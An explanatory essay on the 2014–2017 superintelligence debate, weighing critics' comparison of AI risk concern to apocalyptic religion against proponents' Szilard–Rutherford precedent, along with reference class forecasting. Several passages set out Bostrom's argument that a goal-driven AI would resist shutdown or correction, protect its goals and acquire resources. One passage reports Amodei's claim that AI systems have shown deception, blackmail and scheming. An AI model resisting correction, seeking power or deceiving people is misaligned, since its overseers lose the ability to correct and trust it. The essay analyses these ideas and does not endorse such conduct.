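# Apocalyptic cults and Leo Szilard: two rival precedents in the superintelligence debate of 2014–2017

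## The argument over superintelligence after 2014 and the use of precedents in it

Superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published a book with that title. He argued that such a machine could, by default, cause a catastrophe for humanity, and that people would have to learn to control it before building it. People at a few small institutes and on a few mailing lists had discussed the idea for years. After the book came out, famous scientists and businessmen took up the idea, and newspapers covered it.

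Nobody in 2014 could test Bostrom's claims on a superintelligent machine, so much of the argument that followed was about precedent. Some critics compared the claims to an apocalyptic religion, with believers, a coming being of enormous power and an end of the world. If they were right, the people who feared AI were one more sect. Proponents pointed to Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a day after Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power. This comparison implied that people who dismissed the fear of AI were repeating Rutherford's mistake.

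### Bostrom's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Machines may one day surpass human beings in general intelligence.
2. Their ability may then rise very fast, because AI systems could do the work of improving AI systems. The usual name for this is an intelligence explosion.
3. Goals are independent of ability. A very capable machine could have almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and easier to reach if the machine keeps running.
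5. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goal would therefore have both a reason to resist correction and the means to do so. Its makers must solve the problem of control beforehand.

On the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom himself illustrates the stakes with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans hold that position because of their brains, and they could lose it to something with a better brain. Their one advantage is that "we get to make the first move."

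The third and fourth steps are the least familiar, and they were published before the book. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the third step the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine which ends a system has. A brilliant system could spend its existence counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and Bostrom thinks a machine with a goal like that would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals real machines will have. Bostrom also allows some exceptions, such as a very dim system that might be unable to hold complicated motives.

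The fourth step is the instrumental convergence thesis. Take a machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi. It has a reason to stay on and to protect its current goal, because it would stop computing digits if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it compute more digits. It would have these reasons even without a fear of death or a desire for power. Bostrom cautiously writes that "many" intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue such sub-goals. He also describes cases where an agent would rewrite its own goals, such as when it wants others to trust it in a bargain.

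Much of the urgency comes from the second step. If ability rose slowly, engineers could find a bad goal in a fairly weak machine, fix it and try again, which is how people make most technologies safe. The case for solving control in advance is strongest if there is little time between a machine that people can correct and one that they can't.

### Who took part

Four names came up repeatedly on the worried side: Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; Stephen Hawking, the best-known physicist alive; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard textbook on AI; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that had worked on the problem since before the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had developed many of the arguments. The critics who matter most here are Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual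 reality; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory; Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist; and Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*.

The main texts and statements, in order:

- July 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain, and in September in the United States.
- August 2014: Musk recommends the book on Twitter and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
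- 14 November 2014: Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, objects to the "layer of religious thinking" in a technical field. The website Edge publishes the piece with replies from eighteen commenters, Brooks and Kelly among them.
- 18 November 2014: MIRI answers several of the commenters.
- November 2014: Russell adds a comment to the Edge discussion in which he brings up Rutherford and Szilard.
- December 2014: Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.
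- October 2016: Cegłowski gives a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People."
- April 2017: Kelly publishes "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in *Wired*.
- September 2017: Brooks publishes "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI."

The two sides sometimes argued about the claims themselves. The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the Edge commenters, complained that AI dystopias project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart is different from wanting something, he argued, so why would a clever machine want to take over? MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* replied that Pinker had just stated the orthogonality thesis. MIRI agreed that a machine need not want power for its own sake, but worried that it would seek power because power is useful for nearly everything else it might want. Kelly had doubted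 that a program would gain anything by making itself unalterable, and MIRI answered that this would protect the program's goals. The underlying disagreement was over whether advanced AI systems will single-mindedly pursue a goal at all.

A second misunderstanding was about dates. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the whole case was an extrapolation of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI denied this and cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom and MIRI expected it later than the respondents did, but they wanted work on safety to start at once because they thought the problem would take decades to solve.

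Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, made the same case to a wider public in December 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He reported that surveyed scientists gave an average probability of 8% to "existential catastrophe" and 40% to an outcome that was "on balance good." He also admitted that the points about goals and resources do not by themselves establish a serious threat, since the technical problem might turn out to be easier than it looked. He suggested that the study of AI risk might be where the study of ozone-damaging chemicals was in 1980, shortly before the world dealt with them, or where climate science was in 1975, when a few scientists had gathered the first evidence and there was no consensus. Muehlhauser did not choose between these precedents, and the choice matters because the world has handled ozone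 damage much better than climate change.

### Reference classes and the outside view

Forecasters have terms for this kind of reasoning, which a building project can illustrate. Suppose a city plans a bridge, and its engineers estimate the cost from the drawings by pricing the steel, the labour and the months on site. They are taking the inside view, which means judging a claim by its own arguments and evidence. The city treasurer could instead ignore the drawings and ask how the final costs of earlier bridges compared with their budgets. That would be taking the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar-looking claims have fared, without weighing its content. The earlier bridges are the reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new case to predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way, such as running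 over budget.

The treasurer will usually forecast the cost more accurately than the engineers. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a study of transport projects, Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that bridges and tunnels cost on average 33.8% more than forecast, so the treasurer should expect a bill of about $134 million. Accuracy had not improved in the seventy years for which he had cost data, and planners seemed not to learn from past overruns. None of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues had reviewed started from a reference class.

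Flyvbjerg also retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky is the origin of the method. Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone wrote down how long the job would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert realised that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team was, if anything, slightly worse than those teams. It carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum. The expert had already known the base rate but had not thought to consult it when making the first guess.

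The outside view deserves its good reputation, but its forecast depends on which class of past projects is used. The treasurer's bridge will carry both trains and cars, and by Flyvbjerg's figures rail projects overrun by 44.7% on average and road projects by 20.4%. The treasurer can defend a forecast of $145 million, $134 million or $120 million from the same data, depending on whether the project counts as a railway, a bridge or a road. Narrowing the class does little to help. Bridges that carry both trains and cars are a closer match, and those in the same country are closer still, but each step leaves fewer examples, until the class contains only the unbuilt bridge itself. Flyvbjerg tells planners to choose a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, which is sensible advice but leaves the choice to judgment. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure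 Projects* (2013), which sets out the same method, concedes that picking the class "involves both art and science."

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it arise in all the main theories of probability, at least wherever they are definite enough to guide reasoning. Most philosophers had treated it as a defect only in the theory that a probability simply is a frequency in some class. Hájek proposed treating probability as conditional from the start. The project has one probability of overrunning given that it is a bridge and another given that it is a railway, and there is no further fact about *the* probability. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but Hájek accepted that it leaves the practical problem of which one the treasurer should act on.

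Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once. The same tools cannot solve it for a single case, such as the arrival of superintelligence, if that happens.

Flyvbjerg, who advocates the outside view, grants that it can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Proponents of Bostrom's argument can fairly cite this, but practically everyone who has announced the end of the world has also thought their case was unprecedented.

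### Reference class tennis

Reference class tennis is a dispute in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own and neither shows why its class fits better. The phrase dates back at least to November 2009 on Less Wrong, a web forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky had founded. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the pseudonymous member taw (2009) suggested that people who predict doom on scientific grounds belong to a class that is almost always wrong, and gave the prophets of overpopulation and peak oil as examples. Yudkowsky replied that a remarkable number of disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis." He argued that people judge by hunches, each trained on some set of cases, and can only point to those cases when they have to defend the hunch. Another reader gave the example of a bear, which is both a land mammal, a class whose members are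 mostly harmless, and a carnivorous predator, a class whose members are mostly dangerous. In response, taw pointed out that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects.

People made this complaint before it had a name. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 exchange on a futurist mailing list, one writer proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unique events and counting how many came true. The other objected that where no reference class is obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'."

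By early 2010 people on the forum were arguing over which class of past events to use in forecasting the intelligence explosion, which they often called the Singularity. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes three choices, which led to very different forecasts. taw had put the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil," and gave that class a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson put it among the great accelerations of growth. By Hanson's figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860, and the industrial economy now doubles in about 15. On that pattern, the next mode of growth would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human design,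 and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish.

taw's class comes close to millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of the world, usually with rescue for some, is near. (The word refers to the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars use it for secular movements too.) As taw worded it, though, the class is wider than that. Someone who predicted in 1780 that steam engines would remake the world also believed in a coming new world, and was right. The score of zero survives only if such people are left out, and it would be cheating to leave them out because they were right. Yudkowsky's class has the opposite weakness. It has two members, and a man who already expected a third had picked them.

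Yudkowsky preferred to stop comparing and argue about causes. He pointed out that the experiments favouring the outside view concern things like Christmas shopping, where students who made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas but finished about three days before it. Those cases closely resemble one another, he argued, while self-improving AI does not belong with them or with any other group of cases that people have sampled. Hanson protested that he had never tried to close the discussion, and Yudkowsky conceded that he usually didn't. More importantly, Hanson replied that arguments about causes also rely on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that it is fair to ask how well earlier forecasters did when they relied on them.

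## The critics' case: AI risk concern as apocalyptic religion

Jaron Lanier, Maciej Cegłowski and Kevin Kelly, among the best-known critics of Bostrom's argument, all called the belief in superintelligence religious, but each meant something different. Lanier was talking about who profits from the belief, Cegłowski about whether to trust the clever people who hold it, and Kelly about how little evidence believers had. The critics mostly didn't ask how accurate earlier forecasters had been. Their three complaints are independent, so a reader can accept any one and reject the others.

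### Lanier and the unpaid translators

Lanier objected to the way of talking about AI shared by people who welcome a machine takeover and people who dread it. He argued that both groups anticipate a threshold, "an end of days," after which a new kind of being holds supreme power. He thought technical people who had rejected traditional religion had rebuilt one of its worst ideas, an entity that runs the world and that everyone should hold in "terrified awe."

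Lanier starts from the resemblance to religion, but his main complaint is about what the idea of AI does to ordinary people. His best example is automatic translation. For three decades researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could produce translations from two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge number of human translations and used a computer to match phrases in a new document against them. Slang and current events change every day, so the companies that run these services have to keep collecting new examples. By Lanier's account, they take them daily from millions of translators, who don't know about it and get nothing for it.

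Meanwhile the translators' pay and prospects were falling. Lanier argued that the software still depends on translators' work, which makes them the opposite of buggy whips, the example people usually use to dismiss this kind of loss. Nobody needed buggy whips once there were cars.

Lanier argued that the religious element appears when a company presents its software as a mind, with a name and perhaps a face. Customers then suppose that the mind did the translating, and nobody thinks of paying the people who supplied the example translations, who are said to be "helping the AI." He compared this to telling labourers that they are building pyramids for a god when they are really working for the priests.

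This is a serious argument about pay, but it does little damage to Bostrom's case because it would stand even if he were right about everything. If priests grow rich because they alone can predict a river's floods, the villagers have every reason to resent them, but the river will still rise. The people who own the computers also gain if customers think the software is a marvellous mind, but it is unclear what they gain if customers think it will kill them.

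Lanier did address the danger directly, with a thought experiment in which someone learns to print cheap little drones that can fly around and kill people. He thought it made no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent them out. The drones do the harm in each case, so he argued that society should control drones, and that talk of AI is a way to avoid that difficult political job. He added that no algorithm of the time was good enough to run such a campaign. But the example assumes that the AI system is no better at this than the teenagers. Bostrom was worried about an opponent that plans better than people do, which would be harder for the police to stop because it could predict their next move.

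Lanier relied mostly on the resemblance between AI risk concern and religion. His example of the translators is real, but it concerns wages, and his history of religion is a general remark about priesthoods that gives no dates or names. The closest he came to citing a track record was the "AI winters," periods when researchers lost funding because they hadn't delivered what they promised. Those failures are evidence against people who say that thinking machines will arrive soon. Lanier didn't say how many such promises there had been, and he included no failed prophecies of doom.

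He also warned against "premature mystery reduction," his name for pretending to understand something before one does. Even if progress is accelerating, we can't conclude that superintelligence is near without knowing how much progress it requires. This is an equally good objection to confident dates for superintelligence and to confidence that it is a long way off.

### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

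Cegłowski gave his talk to a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He set out Bostrom's premises at some length and answered them with about a dozen objections on the merits. He joked that Stephen Hawking, one of the cleverest people alive, couldn't have talked a cat into a cat carrier, to show that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control. He also denied the orthogonality thesis, because he thought that complex minds probably have complex motives and that a machine able to discuss Shakespeare wouldn't devote itself to paper clips.

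Cegłowski then gave his listeners a reason to stay unconvinced even if they lost the argument. He asked them to imagine that people in robes and beads come to the door and say that a UFO will reach Earth in two years and humanity must prepare for it. They answer every question you ask for an hour, and by the end you believe them completely. Cegłowski argued that you still shouldn't join, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, which you know from experience are signs of a cult. Their case is perfect on the inside view, but the outside view, which he said "doesn't care about content," is enough reason to refuse.

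In his twenties, Cegłowski used to drive home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He decided that he was very persuadable. Later he found the same thought in an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man had read "alternative" histories by various crackpots. Each history convinced Alexander completely, and then the rebuttal convinced him too. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced. He called this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness." Cegłowski recommended it to anyone who meets a believer in superintelligence, because he thought such people were often extremely clever and could "argue you into the ground" without necessarily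 being right.

This is often good advice for someone with no training in the subject. Most people who have refused to join a cult were right to do so, even though they never refuted its doctrine.

Alexander could be sure that most of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong, because the histories contradicted one another. Cegłowski offered no such check for superintelligence. His listeners know that the visitors are a cult because he describes them wearing robes. If the visitors had been two astronomers with a photograph of an approaching asteroid, the outside view would have been a reason to listen to them. The story doesn't show which pair Bostrom's supporters resemble, and at least one supporter, the textbook author Russell, didn't resemble a cultist.

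Cegłowski also used "outside view" more loosely than Flyvbjerg does. Flyvbjerg's planner looks up what earlier bridges cost, whereas Cegłowski asked his audience to judge what sort of people were making the claim. He gave no figures on how often similar warnings had proved right. Nobody needs such figures for UFO cults, but they would be worth having for strange warnings from technically competent people.

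The advice also has a drawback, since a true warning would get the same reception as a false one. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher who had worried about AI for years recalls asking others in the field whether their work might kill everyone. Most of them politely changed the subject without looking for a mistake in the argument. The researcher describes this as being treated "like I'm in a cult."

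To show that fear of AI belongs with the robed visitors, Cegłowski listed three resemblances under the heading "Religion 2.0" and added a fourth in a later passage on simulated worlds:

- **A god.** The machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and it is either benevolent or the Devil. Committed atheists can believe in it because they expect to build it themselves.
- **Urgency.** The fate of the world hangs on what people do now.
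- **Money.** "And of course, they need money!"
- **Eternal life, by four routes.** Medical nanotechnology could keep the body young. A scan of the brain, even a dead or frozen one, could let a person live on in a computer. An AI system could reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories, or grow them afresh in a simulation from their DNA. And if this world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups and might agree to restore them.

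Urgency and appeals for money are weak evidence that concern about AI risk is religious, because real emergencies produce them too. Engineers who find a dam cracking will also say that the town must act now and that they need funds. The promise of eternal life is much stronger evidence, because it gives people who badly want to live forever a motive to find superintelligence plausible, regardless of the arguments. The worried side shares this motive with the optimists. Cegłowski quoted Bostrom's estimate that, if each happy life were one tear of joy, the happiness at stake would refill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia."

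But the motive could explain only why Bostrom's supporters thought superintelligence was possible or near. It doesn't explain why they thought the machine would be a disaster by default, since nobody hopes for that. Cegłowski could fairly reply that religions have hells as well as heavens, and that a frightening story with an escape in it holds people better than a pleasant one. That may be true, but it is a theory about believers' minds, and his only evidence for it was the resemblance to religion.

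Cegłowski's last complaint was that programmers were worrying about a godlike machine while their industry put microphones into people's homes, and that the people in charge of this new system of social control were "distracted by a crazy idea." The blog post *Future of AI 5* (2016) had objected five months earlier that a debate about the singularity "as the day of judgment" was crowding out problems that AI already posed. Whether the worry is a distraction from problems like surveillance depends on how likely the catastrophe is. It would be one if the odds were one in a billion, but not if they were one in ten. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk as recently as June 2026.

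### Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly's objection is easier to test because he wrote down what he was objecting to. According to Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), people who expect superhuman AI to take over soon are assuming five things:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. People will build AI with a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
3. People can make human intelligence in silicon.
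4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly found no evidence for any of them and concluded that an idea based on them is "more akin to a religious belief."

He argued against each in turn. He thought intelligence isn't a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also denied that human minds are general-purpose. He saw them as one peculiar kind among a vast number of possible minds, and argued that any mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

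Kelly accepted that any computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited time and memory. But real machines have neither, he argued, so a mind made of chips will think differently from one made of wet tissue. He also argued that because every physical quantity known to science is finite, intelligence probably has a limit too, and he saw no reason to assume that this limit is far above people, who might already be near it.

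Kelly called the fifth assumption "thinkism," the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells themselves, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He thought the same applied to AI, since inventing a better mind probably takes trial and error as well as thought.

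Kelly also looked for evidence of exponential growth. The AI experts he asked said they had no measure of intelligence on which to plot it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google and the most famous believer in the singularity, told him that AI improves one level at a time, with each level taking exponentially more computing and complexity than the one before. Kelly observed that this is almost the opposite of an explosion, since the effort required grows exponentially while the results improve slowly.

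Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly is right on all five points. It needn't resemble a human mind or grow without limit, because "it only needs to outperform us."

Felten then used baseball to answer the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Playing center field takes many separate skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every major league center fielder is still far better at it than Felten, because each one beats him at every skill. One mind can be smarter than another in the same way. A reader of the post objected that everyone knows which skills a center fielder needs and how to measure them, but nobody knows this about intelligence. The objection is reasonable, but it shows that the comparison is hard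 to make, whereas Kelly had said that it made no sense.

Felten conceded to Kelly that if machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, machines will overtake people gradually, at one thing after another, rather than on a single day. He thought machines would almost certainly surpass people eventually, quite possibly within his readers' lifetimes, but he didn't think this was imminent.

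Most of Kelly's list also doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument. The argument doesn't require a machine that thinks like a person, and the machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi is dangerous partly because it doesn't think like one. Nor does it require unlimited intelligence, just a good deal more than people have. The fifth assumption is made by people who expect AI to bring paradise, not by Bostrom. Kelly's objection to the intelligence explosion is stronger. If improving an AI system takes slow experiments in the real world, Bostrom's argument loses much of its urgency.

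The step from "no evidence" to "religion" is the weakest part of Kelly's essay. Kelly predicted that AI would turn out to be hundreds of new species of thinking, none of them superhuman in every respect. In 2017 he had no data about that future either, yet it would be silly to call his prediction a faith. People often make forecasts on thin evidence, and some of those forecasts are just premature.

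Kelly seems to have partly recognized this. Near the end he grants that the chance of an AI singularity is "greater than zero," compares it to an asteroid strike, and agrees with those who want to work on making AI friendly. He objects only to letting such a remote danger govern policy. His argument is about probability, and it is much milder than his title suggests.

Kelly's only historical example is the cargo cult. On some Pacific islands that military planes had supplied during the Second World War, people prayed for the planes to return. Kelly writes that superhuman AI *could* be another such cult, whose believers wait decade after decade for their goods. This is a guess about how things will look in a century, so it can't be evidence about who is right today. The comparison also fits people who expect gifts from AI much better than people who expect it to kill them.

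### Did anyone count?

Lanier, Cegłowski and Kelly all rely to some extent on the idea that predictions of this kind fail, but none of them counted past prophecies. Only taw, on Less Wrong in 2010, had given a figure, zero, for how often such predictions come true.

Other critics made a stronger case by citing past predictions. A 2017 essay in *boundary 2* about what it calls the "Church of AI" points out that for more than half a century experts had placed human-level AI about 10 to 20 years away. That record is a reason to distrust the predicted dates, but human-level AI may still arrive. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* goes further and cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 occasions on which a prominent person predicted the end of the world, mostly on the authority of Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Whether the list applies to Bostrom depends on whether an argument about machines belongs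 with mostly religious prophecies, which is what the two sides dispute.

### What scholars of religion made of it

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made the comparison with much more care in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), four years before Bostrom's book. He compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts of the first and second centuries, and found much the same story in both, in which people suffer in weak bodies in a world where they don't belong but will soon receive better bodies in a better world. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the better body is virtual and the better world is cyberspace. Geraci also uses the example of Kelly, who in 1999 had described the programmers of simulated worlds as the gods of those worlds.

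Geraci also suggested that religious promises help raise enthusiasm, and therefore money, for AI research. This doesn't fit Kurzweil very well, since he was already famous and successful for his practical work on text and speech recognition. The parallels are hard to deny, but Moravec and Kurzweil were enthusiasts, so they are much better evidence about the hope for superintelligence than about the fear of it.

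The anthropologist Beth Singler brought the subject to a wider public with *fAIth* (2017), published in the magazine Aeon. She asked why such aggressively secular people use such religious language. In a passage excerpted by RealClearReligion, she lists AI "oracles," technology "evangelists" and loose talk about angels and gods. She also notes that the media regularly anoint Kurzweil a "prophet." Some of the religious vocabulary therefore comes from journalists rather than from the people they write about.

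Her later paper, *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), gives another reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from religious vocabulary. It examines the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which people use online when their video does well or they get a good job through an app. One traveller felt blessed by the algorithm after finding an empty row of seats on a long flight. Presumably few of these people have a view about superintelligence. If people use religious language this readily about software, its use by people who fear AI is weak evidence that their fear is religious.

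Behaviour is better evidence than vocabulary, and one famous case dates from 2010, when a Less Wrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do good, might punish everyone who knew it was possible but failed to help build it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* traces how the idea draws on older religious arguments and treats the reaction to it as "implicit religion," meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. The chaplain Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls it "AI hell." He reports that Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the discussion had done psychological harm to some readers. So at least a few people on the forum feared a machine much as others have feared damnation. This is the best evidence in the comparison, but it concerns the members of one forum, and none of Bostrom's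 five steps depends on the punishment of unbelievers.

Epstein's other main example is a real church. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered Way of the Future with the American tax authorities for the worship of a god based on AI. He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023, which he said involved a couple of thousand people. His church doesn't much resemble MIRI, because he hoped that the machines would guide humanity.

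Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, found more parallels than any of the hostile critics and drew the opposite conclusion. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes late medieval theologians who frightened themselves by imagining an all-powerful God whom human morality could not bind. They distinguished what such a God could do from what God had chosen to do. AI researchers now draw a similar distinction between a superintelligence that shares human aims and one that doesn't.

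To consider whether this ancestry discredits the modern idea, Moynihan turns to a dispute between two German philosophers about progress. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the idea of progress was only a secular version of the Christian hope for the end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg answered in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. In his account, they then relied on progress to do what religion had left undone, and went wrong when they expected it to do all of it. Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. The danger can be real, while the expectation that a well-behaved superintelligence will permanently solve all of history's problems is left over from Christian belief in the millennium.

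He also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order and the universe finally makes sense, whereas after an extinction the universe continues with nobody left to care. Bostrom's catastrophe is clearly an extinction, with no judgment and no saved remnant, so it is an odd fit for millenarianism.

### Andreessen and Amodei

By 2023 critics had taken the comparison from conference talks into arguments about regulation. That June, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the AI risk movement a "millenarian apocalypse cult" in an essay.

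Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, compares the push for AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, he argues, the Baptists are the true believers, and the bootleggers are the executives who want regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. His argument adds an explanation missing from Lanier's account of how the owners of the machines could profit from fear of them.

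He then argues that the fear itself is a category error. In his view, AI is mathematics and code, it isn't alive, and it will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He thinks the people who worry about AI mostly have no answer, and because some of them also call for violence, he questions their motives on three grounds. He says that some people who build AI confess to its dangers to boast about its importance, that professional experts on AI risk are bootleggers because they earn their living from the alarm, and that the movement as a whole has become a cult.

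Andreessen bases the cult charge on geography. He points out that California has produced thousands of cults, among them the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and that some of them ended in violence. He thinks that people who talk about airstrikes on data centres are heading the same way. To show that AI researchers belong on this list, he would still need to identify something that they share with the Manson Family but not with, say, the state's earthquake scientists.

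His rule about motives also applies to him. His firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures TIME took from the news site The Information, and strict regulation could cost it a great deal. Whether a machine is alive also doesn't matter to Bostrom's argument, which depends on a machine acting effectively towards a goal, as a chess program already does.

Andreessen did appeal to a historical record, but it was of panics about technology, not of cults. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old fears about inventions, and mentions electric lighting, cars and radio as things people once expected to ruin the world or society. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, asked whether anyone had ever *correctly* predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. He was right to ask, because no one can work out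 how often alarms are false from a collection that contains only false ones.

The best part of Andreessen's essay is its demand for a testable hypothesis. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, partly answered it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei warns of catastrophe himself but criticizes some others who do. He urges readers to avoid "doomerism," by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way." He argues that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. In his account, they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and a backlash followed. In a footnote, he rejects prophecies of salvation for the same reasons.

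Amodei is criticising a way of thinking, but he still believes the danger is real and that the world was considerably closer to it in 2026 than in 2023. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power, because he thinks its supporters have mistaken vague reasoning for a proof. But he reports that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming. Researchers can test for such behaviour, so at least part of the worry has become the kind of hypothesis that Andreessen asked for.

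Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about AI risk, complained of "asymmetric bothsidesism" in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and accused Amodei of attacking anyone who spoke too plainly or sounded too weird. Amodei's passage on doomerism names nobody, so readers can't check whether the people he had in mind lacked evidence or were merely tactless.

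## The proponents' case: Szilard, Rutherford and the chain reaction

Stuart Russell answered Brooks, who thought dangerous AI was centuries away, in a comment on Edge titled "Of Myths and Moonshine." Edge had asked for no more than 500 words, and Russell used about a quarter of his on nuclear physics. He borrowed the phrase "miracle of understanding" from another commenter, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer. MIRI had published its answer to the other commenters before Russell's comment appeared, and later added a note that he had echoed some of its points.

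### Centuries or hours

Russell opens with Szilard's memory of 3 March 1939, when he demonstrated that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard switched off the equipment and went home with very little doubt that "the world was headed for grief." Russell then goes back to 11 September 1933, when Rutherford warned that hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms were "the merest moonshine." The next day Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each atom that a neutron breaks up releases more neutrons to break up others. Russell, following the historian Richard Rhodes, says Szilard was crossing a road next to Russell Square in London. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, places him on nearby Southampton Row, thinking about *The Times*'s report of Rutherford's speech.

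When an authority declares something impossible, Russell writes, the wait for the miracle of understanding that makes it possible "may sometimes be measured" in hours, rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested. He adds that none of this proves that AI, gray goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines) or strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves) will end the world. He thinks nobody needs a proof, just a convincing argument that the chance is "more-than-infinitesimal." The story is therefore a reason not to dismiss the danger on an expert's word, but Russell needs a separate argument that the danger exists.

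In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published three days before Lanier's piece, Brooks told readers not to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years," though he didn't quite say that dangerous AI was impossible. His reason was that so much was missing. A program could learn to pick out cats in videos without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, circles a dirty patch until the dirt is gone, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. Aircraft had flown for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that required engineers to work out the mathematics of stalling, not just faster computers. Brooks thought that each missing part of a malevolent AI would be much harder than that.

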